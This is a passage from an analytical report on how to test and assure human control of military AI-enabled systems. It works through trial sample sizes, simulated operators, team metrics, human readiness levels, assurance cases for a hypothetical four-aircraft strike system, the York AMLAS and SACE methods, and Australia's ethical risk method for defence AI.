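Testers who see no failures in 30 trials can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 10 per cent. This is the same calculation that required 59 successes in a row for the four aircraft. To support a rate below 1 per cent with the same confidence, testers need 299 trials without a failure. In general, *n* trials without a failure support a failure rate below about 3/*n*.

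The uncertainty is no smaller when some trials fail. In the invented trial described earlier, operators stopped 26 of 30 mistaken strikes. The true rate could be from about 70 to 95 per cent by Wilson's method, a standard way to calculate such intervals. Operators made an informed choice in time in only 15 of the 30, so the true rate of timely, informed choices could be from 33 to 67 per cent.

Comparing two good systems takes even more trials. Testers need about 1,800 independent decisions with each system to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between joint accuracies of 94.1 and 96.1 per cent at the usual significance level.

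Repeated trials by one operator aren't fully independent, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials. If *k* operators do *m* trials each, and *ρ* measures how strongly one person's results are correlated, the trials are equivalent to about *km*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With 20 operators, 30 trials each and a modest correlation of 0.1, 600 trials are equivalent to only about 154. However many trials those operators do, the equivalent number can't exceed *k*/*ρ*, or 200. On these figures, testing with 20 operators could never support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 per cent.

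Recombining the same people doesn't solve this either. *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (2025), a study of drone teams in virtual reality, had 17 participants in its final analysis. The researchers simulated all 24,310 possible teams of eight from the 17, which produced about 7.3 million team decisions. This is a reasonable way to compare methods of combining people's judgements, but if the 17 participants were unusually careful, all the simulated teams would be unusually careful too.

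Samples of this size are still common. In *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), a study of software that plays a cooperative game with people, 10 participants each played with one machine and another 20 played in pairs. The researchers correctly treated each pair as one unit, so those 20 people produced only 10 data points.

### Getting more from each trial

Simulated operators would end the shortage if they behaved like real ones. In 2024 Helmer judged that nobody had a validated way to simulate operators. Language models have since made simulated people much easier to produce, and *TEAM-SimHRA* (2026) describes a framework that uses several of these models to imitate a team of operators. The paper checks whether measures of the simulated team's behaviour match the historical record, and whether repeated runs give similar results. These checks are sensible, but repeated runs can agree with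 each other and all be wrong, and a simulation that reproduces known events may not predict how a crew will handle new equipment. The paper also calculates the match only over runs that pass a plausibility check, which could make the match look better than it is.

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that simulated users based on language models probably show too little bias, fatigue and emotion, and vary less than real people do. A tester needs to reproduce these traits to simulate an operator supervising four aircraft at the end of a night shift. Kulveit and colleagues recommend simulated users for quick screening, but not as a replacement for real participants. Helmer's judgement therefore still seems to hold for operators of military AI-enabled systems two years later.

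The scale of a simulation can be misleading. Tajima's model produced 270,000 simulated decisions, but the relationship between accuracy and reliance came from those nine data points.

Simulation can still save real operators' time. Testers could run thousands of scenarios with simulated crews, then run the few dozen that cause the most trouble with real crews. Kulveit and colleagues propose a similar sequence that starts with cheap tests of the AI alone, moves to tests with substitutes for the human team, and ends with tests with real participants for systems approaching deployment.

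*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) shows that a late-stage trial can be realistic without endangering anyone. The study put physicians in a mock intensive care ward with a patient mannequin, a data chart, an AI recommender on a screen and an experimenter playing the nurse. A military equivalent would need real consoles and realistic interruptions, but no live weapons.

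Earlier trials can be much simpler, because finding a design fault takes far fewer people than showing that none remain. If a display confuses 3 in 10 operators, a test with five has an 83 per cent chance of revealing the problem. If a fault affects only 1 in 100, the chance is 5 per cent. Helmer noted that testing with people traditionally comes late in development, when changes are hard to make. Testing a rough prototype with a few operators in the first months may therefore do more good than testing the finished product with the same operators.

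In a designed experiment, testers choose the conditions so that the same number of trials gives more information. If each operator uses both versions of a display, differences between operators largely cancel out of the comparison. Testers can also vary workload, time of day and link quality together in balanced combinations, so that every trial helps estimate the effect of each.

The joint accuracy formula also makes testing more efficient. Testers can plant many more mistakes than the software would normally make, estimate *o* and *c* separately, and then combine them with the value of *r* from tests of the software alone. In the earlier invented trial, half the proposals were mistaken. The operators caught 26 of the 30 mistaken ones and overturned 12 of the 30 sound ones, so they were right on 44 of 60, or 73 per cent. But if the software is right 90 per cent of the time in service, joint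 accuracy falls to 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.867, or 63 per cent, because needlessly blocked strikes matter much more when most proposals are sound.

At that accuracy, an error of ten percentage points in *o* changes the result by nine points, while the same error in *c* changes it by one. Testers who want to know joint accuracy should therefore include more proposals that are sound, and those who mainly want to prevent mistaken strikes should include more that are mistaken. The calculation also assumes that operators behave the same when mistakes are rare, but they are probably less alert then.

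A newer method, TEAM-DESIGN, reduces how many tasks the human and the AI agent must also attempt alone for comparison with the team. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) proposes a small pilot in which the human, the agent and the team all attempt the same tasks. The pilot shows whether the team's comparison with the human or with the agent is too close to call, and for which tasks the results of working alone are hard to predict. Testers then use this information in the main evaluation to choose which tasks to repeat with the human alone or the agent alone. The reported result comes from the main evaluation, not the pilot.

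Pooling data across armed forces would address the shortage of people. If five forces each tested 20 operators on the same system, the ceiling in the earlier calculation would rise from 200 independent trials to 1,000. At the Seoul session, Adam Hepworth of the Australian Army called sharing performance data crucial for collaboration and mutual understanding. To combine their results, however, the five forces would have to use the same version of the software, comparable scenarios and the same definition of a caught mistake. Manoj Harjani, a Singaporean researcher on the panel, thought it unrealistic to expect militaries to agree completely, and warned that arguments over standards could become arguments about who wrote them.

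### Catalogues of team metrics

Researchers have proposed more measures of human-machine teams than any project could use. In *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)*, Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues (2018) found over 100 and selected ten for general use. Four concern the human: judgement, allocation of attention, mental computation and human error, especially being in the wrong mode. Three concern the machine: its demand on the operator's attention, its state and its errors. The last three concern the team: productive time, cohesion and interventions.

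The attention measure can help estimate whether the operator can handle her four aircraft. Interaction effort (*IE*) is the time she has to spend on one aircraft, and neglect tolerance (*NT*) is how long she can then leave it before its performance becomes unacceptable. Robot attention demand is *IE*/(*IE* + *NT*), and its inverse, fan-out, is roughly the number of similar aircraft she can handle. If each aircraft needs 20 seconds of attention and can then go 60 seconds without any, the demand is 0.25 and she can handle four. If each needs the 56-second check of a strike proposal and can still go only 60 seconds without attention, she can handle two.

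Damacharla and colleagues report that lower attention demand goes with better performance, though most of the experiments concerned robots and software agents. For human control, low attention demand could be a bad sign, because a crew can lower it by skipping checks. A count of interventions is also ambiguous because it doesn't show whether operators were right to intervene. Testers could calculate *o* and *c* from true and false positives and negatives, which are on the longer list of metrics but not among the final ten.

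The selection also shows how hard it is to agree on metrics. Damacharla and colleagues considered trust, cognitive load and fatigue important, but left them out, partly because these lack objective measures. Yet they included mental computation, which they discuss as if it were much the same as mental workload and cognitive load. They also found other researchers describing the same metric in slightly different ways, and choosing metrics because they were familiar.

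In *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), Chen, Yoon and colleagues compared 12 earlier surveys, including one from 2013 with 42 metrics. They judged that only two covered metrics fully and that none fully covered testbeds, the shared environments in which researchers could compare results. They also noted that most of the 76 studies in a 2022 review took place in laboratories. Their call for standard benchmarks suggests that little had changed since Damacharla's survey.

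Recent experiments measure human-machine teams in different ways. *Human Machine Social Hybrid Intelligence* (2025) measures simulated civilian casualties, the time taken to contain spills, misallocated resources and the number of times people override the software. *DASH* (2025), a study of teams under deception, measures the share of missions completed, the share of team members an attacker has compromised, cost, and the accuracy of shared information. Each set of measures suits its own task, but nobody could use the results to say which team was better.

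Much of this variety is unavoidable, because a mine-clearing team and a headquarters staff have different aims. Another obstacle, which Kulveit and colleagues point out, is that established methods need surveys, trained observers or participants who think aloud, and so are impractical on a large scale. They suggest measuring task performance, effects on the human and the quality of collaboration. Official test plans may need only a broad common category. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) lists the performance of the operator-and-system pair, including delegation, trust and override, as a separate dimension of testing. Within that dimension, projects could choose their own mission measures and still report *r*, *o*, *c* and decision times in the same way.

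### Human readiness levels

Human readiness levels address the separate problem of equipment being technically finished before anyone has checked whether people can use it. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2022) gives the example of an Army system whose developers had not fully analysed the users' tasks, had made key functions hard to use, and had not required that a person be able to carry it.

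The scale, published as the American standard ANSI/HFES 400-2021, has nine levels to match the technology readiness levels that NASA created in the 1970s. Yalim and Handley (2025) list them in *Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems*. Levels 1 to 3 cover research into what users need and end with requirements for the design. Levels 4 to 6 run from modelling and tests of single tasks to a demonstration of the mature design in a realistic simulation or real environment. At level 7, representative users test the design with the system's hardware and software in an operational environment. Level 8 requires testing and approval in mission operations, and level 9 requires successful use across the intended range of conditions, with continued monitoring of human performance.

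A project should move up both scales together. At level 4 on both scales, engineers test components in a laboratory while human factors specialists compare possible designs through modelling and single-task tests, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Setting standards*. If the four-aircraft system had reached technology level 7 but only human level 4, a buyer would know that nobody had yet tried the whole job with representative crews. The Pentagon adopted the standard in August 2025, according to the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering's *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025). One of its directors said the department previously had no way to quantify this kind of maturity.

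*Human Readiness Levels and Human Views as Tools for User-Centered Design* (Handley, See and Savage-Knepshield, 2024) explains that a standard set of questions produces a single number. The number is easy to report but is a poor measure of how well people perform, because none of the nine level descriptions gives a number of users or an acceptable error rate. *Human System Integration Framework (HSIF) Activities to Support Human Readiness Levels (HRLs)* (Handley, 2025) points out that the standard also relies on the organisation's existing policies for how to produce the evidence for a level. Two projects could therefore both claim level 7, one after testing five fresh volunteers and the other after testing 50 tired crews.

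Yalim and Handley adapt the scale to AI by requiring a technical and a social test at every level. Their example is software that ranks maintenance jobs. At level 4, the model must meet its performance targets and maintenance staff must try a prototype. This would prevent a high accuracy score from making up for missing user tests, but each project would still have to choose the pass marks.

### The right baseline

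Perfection is a reasonable aim for a few functions, such as preventing weapon release after a stop command has arrived. But requiring it for every decision would rule out equipment that makes fewer mistakes than the crews now doing the job. The usual alternative is to set the pass mark by comparing the human-machine team with people working without the system.

*Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) cites a review by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues of more than 100 papers. The review found that groups of humans and AI outperformed humans alone but, on average, did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Testers therefore need to compare the team with the machine alone as well as with the human alone.

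Suppose that people without software make the right decision 88 per cent of the time. With the 95 per cent algorithm described earlier, joint accuracy is 94.1 per cent. A supplier could truthfully claim a gain of 6.1 points over people alone, without mentioning that the operators made the result 0.9 points less accurate than the algorithm alone.

That loss wouldn't necessarily justify removing the operators. In 1,000 proposals, they reduce the number of mistaken strikes from 50 to 40 but also block 19 sound ones. If a mistaken strike does more than about twice as much harm as blocking a sound one, the operators are still worth keeping.

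The human baseline also has to be fair. A supplier's software could easily beat an exhausted crew with poor radios, but the supplier would learn little about whether the software was better than new radios and more sleep. Testers should give the comparison crew the equipment, training and time it would realistically have if the military didn't buy the system.

A fair comparison of accuracy can still miss an increase in the number of decisions. If a crew without software considers 20 possible targets a day and gets 88 per cent right, it makes an average of 2.4 wrong decisions a day. If the software lets the same crew consider 200 a day with a joint accuracy of 94.1 per cent, the average rises to 11.8. The crew is more accurate but makes nearly five times as many mistakes. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the extra 180 decisions achieve and who is harmed by the extra mistakes,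 so testers should report totals as well as rates.

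## Assurance cases: claims, evidence and the argument between them

After measuring operators' awareness, time margins and joint accuracy, a project team still has to show that these results justify putting the system into service. An assurance case sets out that reasoning so that someone else can check it. It is a structured set of claims, the evidence for them and the argument that connects the two. Engineers call it a safety case when the claims concern safety.

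### From reactors to software

Safety cases come from industries where one accident can kill many people. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) traces the underlying risk analysis to American nuclear engineers of the Cold War. One of them, Chauncey Starr, held that engineers could calculate risks but society had to decide which ones to accept. In Britain, safety cases spread after an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. A public inquiry recommended that each operator demonstrate the safety of its own platform rather than only follow detailed rules.

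Other industries have since taken up the method. According to *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), the US Food and Drug Administration asks makers of infusion pumps for safety cases, and international standards recommend them for road vehicles, railway electronics and radioactive waste.

Assurance cases suit new technology because detailed rules depend on experience with older designs. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021), a report for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), describes a trend towards setting high-level objectives and leaving developers to show how they have met them. A top claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague to test, so developers break it into sub-claims until evidence can support or refute each one directly. Any claim left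 unjustified is an assumption. Each time developers break down a claim, they also need a side claim that explains why the sub-claims are together enough to establish it.

Each part of an assurance case can fail even when the others seem sound. If the manufacturer claims in a brochure that the operator of four aircraft is always in control but provides no test results, buyers have no basis for trusting the claim. If the manufacturer hands over 10,000 hours of flight logs but nobody has said what result would count as a failure, the buyer has evidence but no claim to test with it.

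A missing argument is harder to notice than a missing claim or missing evidence. Suppose a manufacturer claims that operators can stop strikes, and shows that the stop button worked 1,000 times out of 1,000 on a test bench. Both the claim and the evidence are clear, but no argument connects the button's reliability to an operator's ability to stop a strike. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* treats this as the most worrying failure because it looks like assurance, and argues that the failure is more likely when software changes after testing.

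### A case for the four aircraft

Suppose the project team keeps the alarm and lengthens the operator's window from 40 seconds to 75. The team wants to claim that, in daylight and over open country, a trained operator supervising all four aircraft can stop at least 19 out of 20 unwanted strikes before weapon release.

Civil regulators ask for similar evidence. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop about inspection robots, held with six British regulatory and assurance bodies. Participants expected the evidence to include guarantees that operators can intervene when needed. They also wanted a case to state its assumptions about the system and its surroundings, and to address foreseeable misuse by operators.

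The claim about the four aircraft breaks down into five sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What the argument has to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Information: the console shows what the operator needs to judge a proposal | Analysis of the task with experienced operators; comparison of the display with the recorded situation | Why the list of what she needs is complete |
| Time: she can check the proposal and act within 75 seconds | Timed trials in a simulator | Why she would be as fast in service |
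| Understanding: she recognises that a strike is unwanted | Frozen simulations and planted mistakes | Why the planted mistakes resemble real ones |
| Stop function: a stop command cancels the strike at any point before release | Code analysis, bench tests and deliberately induced faults | Why the results apply to the version in service |
| Data link: the command reaches the aircraft and takes effect within 1 second | Times recorded on the aircraft | Why the test signal resembles the signal in the field |

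The project also has to explain how the five sub-claims combine. Suppose the evidence supports a success rate of 95 per cent for time, 95 per cent for understanding and 99 per cent for each of the other three. If failures are independent, all five succeed in 88 per cent of cases (0.95² × 0.99³). If no two failures coincide, the figure is 87 per cent. The overall rate reaches 95 per cent only if all the failures fall in the same few cases. The sub-claims together therefore don't support an overall success rate of 19 in 20, even though each looks strong on its own.

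The project could improve the weakest parts, or it could claim only 17 in 20. It could also test the whole task at once. Supporting 19 in 20 would then take the 59 successes in a row calculated earlier, but supporting 17 in 20 would take only 19. Whole-task trials avoid the problem of combining the figures, while the sub-claims help to explain any failure. Suppose the project chooses 17 in 20 and gets its 19 successes.

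### Attacking the case

A reviewer now looks for reasons why a claim might not hold, which Bloomfield and colleagues call defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim.

The reviewer finds that all the trial crews had slept well and started work that morning. This undercuts the sub-claims on time and understanding, because real crews will also work at night. The project team can narrow the claim to the first six hours of a day shift, or repeat the trials with crews at the end of a night shift. If the repeat trials show that tired operators often need 90 seconds, the doubt becomes a rebuttal, and the team has to lengthen the window or limit the shift.

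She then finds that each operator in the trials watched one aircraft. This is more damaging, because the top claim is about four aircraft and the project has no evidence for it. After noticing the alarm, an operator typically needs another 51 seconds for a full check and a stop, which leaves 24 seconds to notice it. In the invented trial described earlier, three operators who were busy with another aircraft took at least 24 seconds to notice the alarm.

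Four aircraft can also produce two proposals at nearly the same time. If the second alert comes 10 seconds after the first, the operator finishes with the first proposal at 56 seconds and could not stop the second until 107 seconds, which is 22 seconds after the second weapon leaves. Training will not make up that difference. The project could have the software hold back a second proposal until she has dealt with the first, and then test crews with two, three and four aircraft to see how many they can handle. If they can handle only two, the claim has to be limited to two aircraft.

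Finally, the reviewer points out that nobody jammed the data link. Adding "while the link is working" to the claim would make it true but nearly useless, because the enemy can choose when to jam the link. Requiring the operator's approval for each strike, as suggested earlier for lost links, makes more sense here. The project can then replace the sub-claims on the stop function and the link with a claim that the aircraft never releases a weapon without a valid approval, and test that claim under jamming.

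This change also weakens the first two attacks. When a tired or overloaded operator runs out of time, a mistaken strike no longer goes ahead, though a sound one is lost too. The case now depends mainly on how well she understands the proposals, because she may still approve a bad one in a hurry. The project needs new trials that count such approvals, and the commander has to accept that the force will fail to strike some valid targets.

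### The York methods

Researchers at the University of York have published two methods for building such cases. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, cover a single component that uses machine learning, such as the software that classifies vehicles for the four aircraft. AMLAS has six stages and 17 activities. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian braking system for cars and counts 34 resulting pieces of safety evidence.

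The first stage assigns safety requirements to the component. Developers have to consider what people contribute, so if they rely on an operator to catch the software's errors, they must allow for automation bias. In the second stage, they turn these requirements into quantities they can test. For instance, "identify pedestrians" becomes a requirement that the box the software draws around each person be no more than 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit. The requirements must cover both performance and robustness, meaning how well the software copes with inputs that differ somewhat from its training data. They should also reflect the harm each error does, since misreading a 40 mph sign as 70, for example, is worse than misreading it as 30.

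The third stage concerns data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for detecting kidney failure that was trained on patients who were 93.6 per cent male. A vehicle classifier trained mostly on desert images would have a similar weakness in towns. Developers keep separate data sets for building the model, testing it during development and verifying it.

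They train and test the model in the fourth stage, and in the fifth they verify it against the requirements, using data reserved for this. In the sixth they install it in the wider system and test it there. At the end of each stage they fill in a template argument with the evidence from that stage. If a result is bad, they may have to return to any earlier stage.

AMLAS deals mainly with models trained on labelled examples before they enter service. For the four aircraft, it could support a claim about how often the software proposes a mistaken strike, but not a claim that the operator would stop such a strike.

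The second method covers a complete autonomous system. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into eight stages. The examples in the last column apply the stages to the four aircraft.

| SACE stage | What developers have to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | Define what the system does by itself, where, and in which situations | Proposes strikes on vehicles in daylight over open country |
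| 2. Hazardous scenarios | Find combinations of situation and decision that could cause harm | Software proposes a strike on a bus in a dust cloud |
| 3. Safe operating concept | Specify how the system must operate to control those hazards | No weapon release without approval |
| 4. Safety requirements | Turn the concept into requirements for each part of the system | The console marks images that are out of date |
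| 5. Design | Justify the design decisions against the requirements | Reasons for showing one proposal at a time |
| 6. Hazardous failures | Find and reduce dangers that the design itself introduces | The queue hides an urgent proposal |
| 7. Operation out of context | Show that the system recognises the limits of its context, crosses them safely and limits the risk beyond them | Night falls during a mission |
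| 8. Verification | Choose, justify and carry out tests of the requirements | Whole-task trials with crews |

The seventh stage matters most for the worked case. Each time the project team answers an attack by narrowing the claim, it creates a limit that somebody has to notice when the system is in service. If the claim holds for only six hours of a shift, the team needs to say who counts the hours and what happens after six.

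SACE allows for systems in which a person monitors and intervenes, and calls for developers to define who is responsible for what. It covers only work before deployment and does not explicitly deal with several autonomous systems working together, which would be a gap if the four aircraft shared targets. It also assumes that an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe" already exists.

### Use in defence

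The published applications of AMLAS are nearly all civilian. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* lists three: a satellite system for detecting wildfires, the pedestrian braking system, and software that recommends treatment for sepsis. The sepsis software is the closest of the three to military decision support, since a doctor decides whether to follow its recommendations. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) reports applications in healthcare, cars and aerospace, but for defence it mentions only support for policy and guidance.

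The nearest military example is *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (Murali, 2026), a conference talk by a safety engineer at Thales UK on aligning the assurance of naval camera systems with AMLAS. The framework's requirements tighten as the human role moves from in the loop to on the loop and beyond. It is a supplier's framework and falls some way short of a completed case for a ship in service. SACE has even less of a record. Its guidance draws examples from office robots, shuttle buses and cars, and leaves fuller ones to planned case studies. Classified cases may exist for either method.

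Dstl has also paid for work on safety arguments. In *Towards a Safety Argument for Autonomous Systems that use Machine Learning*, McCloskey, Allsopp and Carter (2019) presented nine templates from a study that included York researchers, and sought autonomy projects on which to demonstrate them. The templates by Bloomfield and colleagues followed two years later and cover requirements, hazards, a learned sensor, later changes to the system, and a safety monitor that checks the environment, the system's health and its behaviour.

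One obstacle is how the armed forces divide responsibility for safety. Spayne, Lacey and colleagues (2024) describe the Royal Navy's arrangement in *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?* Equipment authorities use safety cases to show that a machine is safe to operate, while training authorities make sure that people operate it safely. The claim about the four aircraft depends on both, so neither authority could establish it alone. Spayne and colleagues propose a third category, "safe to operate itself safely", with interim approval until a system has built up a record in service. The proposal is preliminary and rests partly on 20 interviews. They also conclude that some autonomous systems will never qualify, which is useful for a project to know before it spends the money.

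### Criticisms and replies

People who write an assurance case for their own product tend to look for evidence that it is safe. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* lists this confirmation bias among the standard criticisms, and it has had fatal results. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that people involved in its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years.

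Khlaaf and Myers West reply that engineers have long dealt with this bias by using defeaters, which are objections to the claims in a case. This is only partly convincing, because a developer who is biased about the claims will probably be biased about the objections too, and may list only those that are easy to answer. Defeaters work better when outsiders supply them. Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops for this purpose, with people from the Ministry of Defence and Dstl and experts from the United States and Germany. They also suggest writing a counter-case that tries to refute the claim. A buyer could also test its reviewers the way operators are tested, by planting flaws in a case and counting how many the reviewers find.

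A second criticism is that nobody can express confidence in a whole case as a number. Bloomfield and colleagues accept this, calling the "calculus of confidence" a research topic, and expect that reviewers will often settle for judging that no significant doubts remain. More trial data would not fully solve the problem, because combat may differ from the trials in some way that makes them worthless. Suppose trials give 95 per cent confidence in a claim, and treat that loosely as a 95 per cent chance that it is true. If we guess that there is a one in five chance of such a difference, we can conclude only that the claim has at least a 0.8 × 0.95, or 76 per cent, chance of being true, and that figure depends on the guess.

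The project can still report times, error rates and sample sizes for each sub-claim where they are meaningful, and list separately the assumptions that nobody can quantify. The official who accepts the case learns more from this than from a single score, because she can see which assumption to worry about.

Numbers for the parts can also show that a requirement can't be met. McCloskey and colleagues note that safety cases for the most critical equipment claim failure rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per hour, while a good AI program might be right a little over 95 per cent of the time on a standard test. The figures aren't directly comparable, since one is a rate per hour and the other a share of answers, but the gap is far too wide for better testing to close. McCloskey and colleagues suggest surrounding the AI with conventional software that keeps it within safe limits.

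Secrecy is harder to answer. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that AI companies conceal how they built their models and armed forces classify how they use them, so outsiders can check neither. An Imperial College London report on AI assurance in British defence and security found that barriers to sharing information within government, and unequal access to it, also hold back assurance by third parties. The UK Ministry of Defence's directive on AI, *JSP 936 Part 1*, refers to assurance question sets and a collection of case studies that the ministry made available only internally.

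Some of this secrecy is necessary. An enemy who knew that the operator needs 75 seconds would try to give her less. Independent assessors with security clearance could examine the full case if the contract gives them access to the company's data as well as the military's. The ministry could also publish the structure of a case without its sensitive values. Citizens could then learn that the project had tested tired crews with a jammed link, which would tell an enemy very little. But citizens would still have to trust the assessors' judgement of the results.

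The last criticism concerns the standard a case has to meet. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers have taken over decisions about acceptable risk that belong to democratic institutions, and have loosened the meaning of "safety case" in the process. They object, for example, that Google DeepMind's safety framework uses safety cases to derive targets, when a safety case should show that a system meets a target somebody else has set. Their examples are mostly company policies and proposals for general-purpose models, which are evidence that the vocabulary has become looser but not that a particular weapon entered service with a weaker threshold.

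The York methods don't remove this risk. Both take the acceptable level of risk as an input, so a flawless case can demonstrate that a system meets a very poor standard. AMLAS lets developers derive the standard from an existing system and set it above or below that system's current performance. Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a threshold because AI fails differently and less predictably than people do. The comparison with existing crews described earlier is still useful, but it shouldn't be the only test, since the system and the crews could both be unacceptably dangerous.

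Established scales make a weak threshold easier to recognise. Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce the safety integrity levels that engineers use for protective functions. At level 1, the lowest, a function fails on 1 to 10 per cent of the occasions when it is needed, and at level 4 on 0.001 to 0.01 per cent. These levels are meant for equipment, but an operator who stops 17 of 20 unwanted strikes fails 15 per cent of the time and would not reach even level 1, although she would if she stopped 19. Demonstrating level 4 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure, which no project could run with human crews. If society demands that level of protection for civilians, most of it has to come from limits on the weapon itself.

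The official who accepts the risk should therefore set the threshold before anyone sees the test results. In the worked case, the project reduced its claim from 19 in 20 to 17 in 20 after calculating what its evidence would support. The lower claim is a fair description of the system, but it allows three unwanted strikes in 20 instead of one.

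## Australia's trusted autonomous systems programme and its ethical risk method

Australia has tried to give project teams a standard way to record the ethical risks of an AI-enabled system and assign someone to deal with each one. The method came out of a 2019 workshop in Canberra organised by the air force, government defence scientists and the then-new Trusted Autonomous Systems Defence Cooperative Research Centre.

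The centre was Australia's first defence cooperative research centre, according to Horne (2022), in *Submission in response to the Independent Review of Domestic Commercial Vessel Safety*. It brought companies, universities and defence scientists together to develop autonomous and robotic technology that people could justifiably trust, with up to A$50 million in funding over seven years. It also ran two shared activities for all its projects, one on the ethics and law of which uses of autonomy are acceptable, and one on assurance, meaning how developers could satisfy regulators that their autonomous systems were safe.

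The centre's funding was for a fixed term, so its lasting influence depends on what other bodies adopted from it. The civil maritime regulator adopted one of its proposals. The centre's ethical method is still available as a technical report, but the AI policy that Defence (the department and the armed forces together) published in March 2026 does not mention it.

### Why regulators relied on exemptions

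A company developing an uncrewed vessel for the navy usually has to satisfy a civil regulator before testing it at sea. If a vessel doesn't fit the rules, the Australian Maritime Safety Authority can accept an equivalent means of compliance or grant an exemption. The first option requires the owner to show that a different material or piece of equipment is as safe as the one in the rules. It isn't available for crewing rules, which are the ones an uncrewed vessel is most likely to break, so the owner has to ask for an exemption. Aviation has a similar difficulty because many of its rules assume that a pilot can see and avoid other aircraft.

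Rachel Horne, Tom Putland and Mark Brady discussed the consequences in *Regulating Trusted Autonomous Systems in Australia* (2023), a paper from the centre's work on accreditation. They found the regulators willing to help but short of resources, which slowed progress. *Trust and Safety* (2021), a chapter to which all three contributed, treats reliance on exemptions as a sign that the rules need to change. They proposed instead that industry, government and universities develop, test and publish assurance and accreditation frameworks, which regulators could then use in a more adaptable regulatory system.

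A hypothetical example shows how this could save time. Suppose each exemption takes an assessor three months, a published standard takes a year to write, and an application under the standard takes one month. The standard saves two months per application, so after six applications it has saved as much time as it took to write. With 30 applications, it cuts total work from 90 months to 42. But companies would help write the tests their own products have to pass, so the regulator would still need enough expertise to reject a weak standard.

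The maritime regulator was open to such ideas early on. In 2019 it and the centre invited 135 experts to a two-day meeting, according to the Australian Maritime Safety Authority's *Australian Autonomous Vessel Forum, 19-20 September 2019* (2019). In May 2023 the regulator approved a test range near Townsville in Queensland where developers can try out uncrewed vessels without a permit, as MarineLink's *Australia Creates Permit-Free, Autonomous Marine Tech Test Area* (2023) reported. The approval lasts five years and covers vessels up to 12 metres long travelling at up to 20 knots. The centre and two partners had advocated such an arrangement. Horne (2024) has since recommended that defence regulators also make a point of enabling tests and trials.

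A range like this makes evidence cheaper to gather. A supplier could use it to measure how long a remote operator takes to notice that a vessel is off course, and how long the stop command takes to work. But maritime accreditation covers collisions, pollution and seaworthiness, so a vessel could pass even if its operator had no real control over its weapons.

### What the method asks a team to write down

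The Canberra workshop lasted three days and drew 104 people from 45 organisations, including the armed forces, universities, arms companies and the Red Cross. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2020) describes how participants posted short claims about what military AI should or shouldn't do, attached evidence for or against them, and rated each other's evidence. The organisers then sorted the material into five "facets" and 20 topics.

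| Facet | Question | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Who is responsible for AI? | Education; command |
| Governance | How is AI controlled? | Effectiveness; integration; transparency; human factors; scope; confidence; resilience |
| Trust | How can AI be trusted? | Sovereign capability; safety; supply chain; test and evaluation; misuse and risks; authority pathway; data subjects |
| Law | How can AI be used lawfully? | Protected symbols and surrender; de-escalation |
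| Traceability | How are the actions of AI recorded? | Explainability; accountability |

In the list of topics, "scope" means the range of decisions that a team gives to the AI. An "authority pathway" is software that makes an operator complete certain steps before acting, and "sovereign capability" is Australia's ability to build the system without foreign suppliers. The list reflects one group's interests over three days, and Devitt and colleagues don't claim it is complete. The organisers left command out of the military functions they used to organise the discussions because it overlapped with the others, but they acknowledged significant evidence that AI would affect command more than any other function.

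When the Australian Department of Defence (2021) released the findings, it presented them as support for possible future policy and as a way to improve communication between software engineers, integrators and operators. The report says it isn't an official position.

The method includes three documents for project teams, starting with a six-part checklist. For the four aircraft, with the original 40-second window, the team's answers might look like this:

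| Checklist item | What the team might write |
|---|---|
| Military context | One operator supervises four uncrewed aircraft, one of them armed, over open country in daylight |
| Types of decision the AI supports | One-off decisions by a single person about whether to strike a vehicle |
| How the AI works with operators, and safeguards against misuse | An alarm announces each proposal; the operator has 40 seconds to stop the strike; only trained crews can arm the aircraft |
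| Ethical frameworks | National AI ethics principles and the law of armed conflict |
| Subject matter experts | A military lawyer, a human factors specialist and a data scientist |
| Verification and validation | Bench tests of the stop command and simulator trials with crews |

Every answer could be true even though 40 seconds is too short for a full check. In the checklist, the team explains how the operator and the software work together, which is useful, but doesn't have to say how well they do so.

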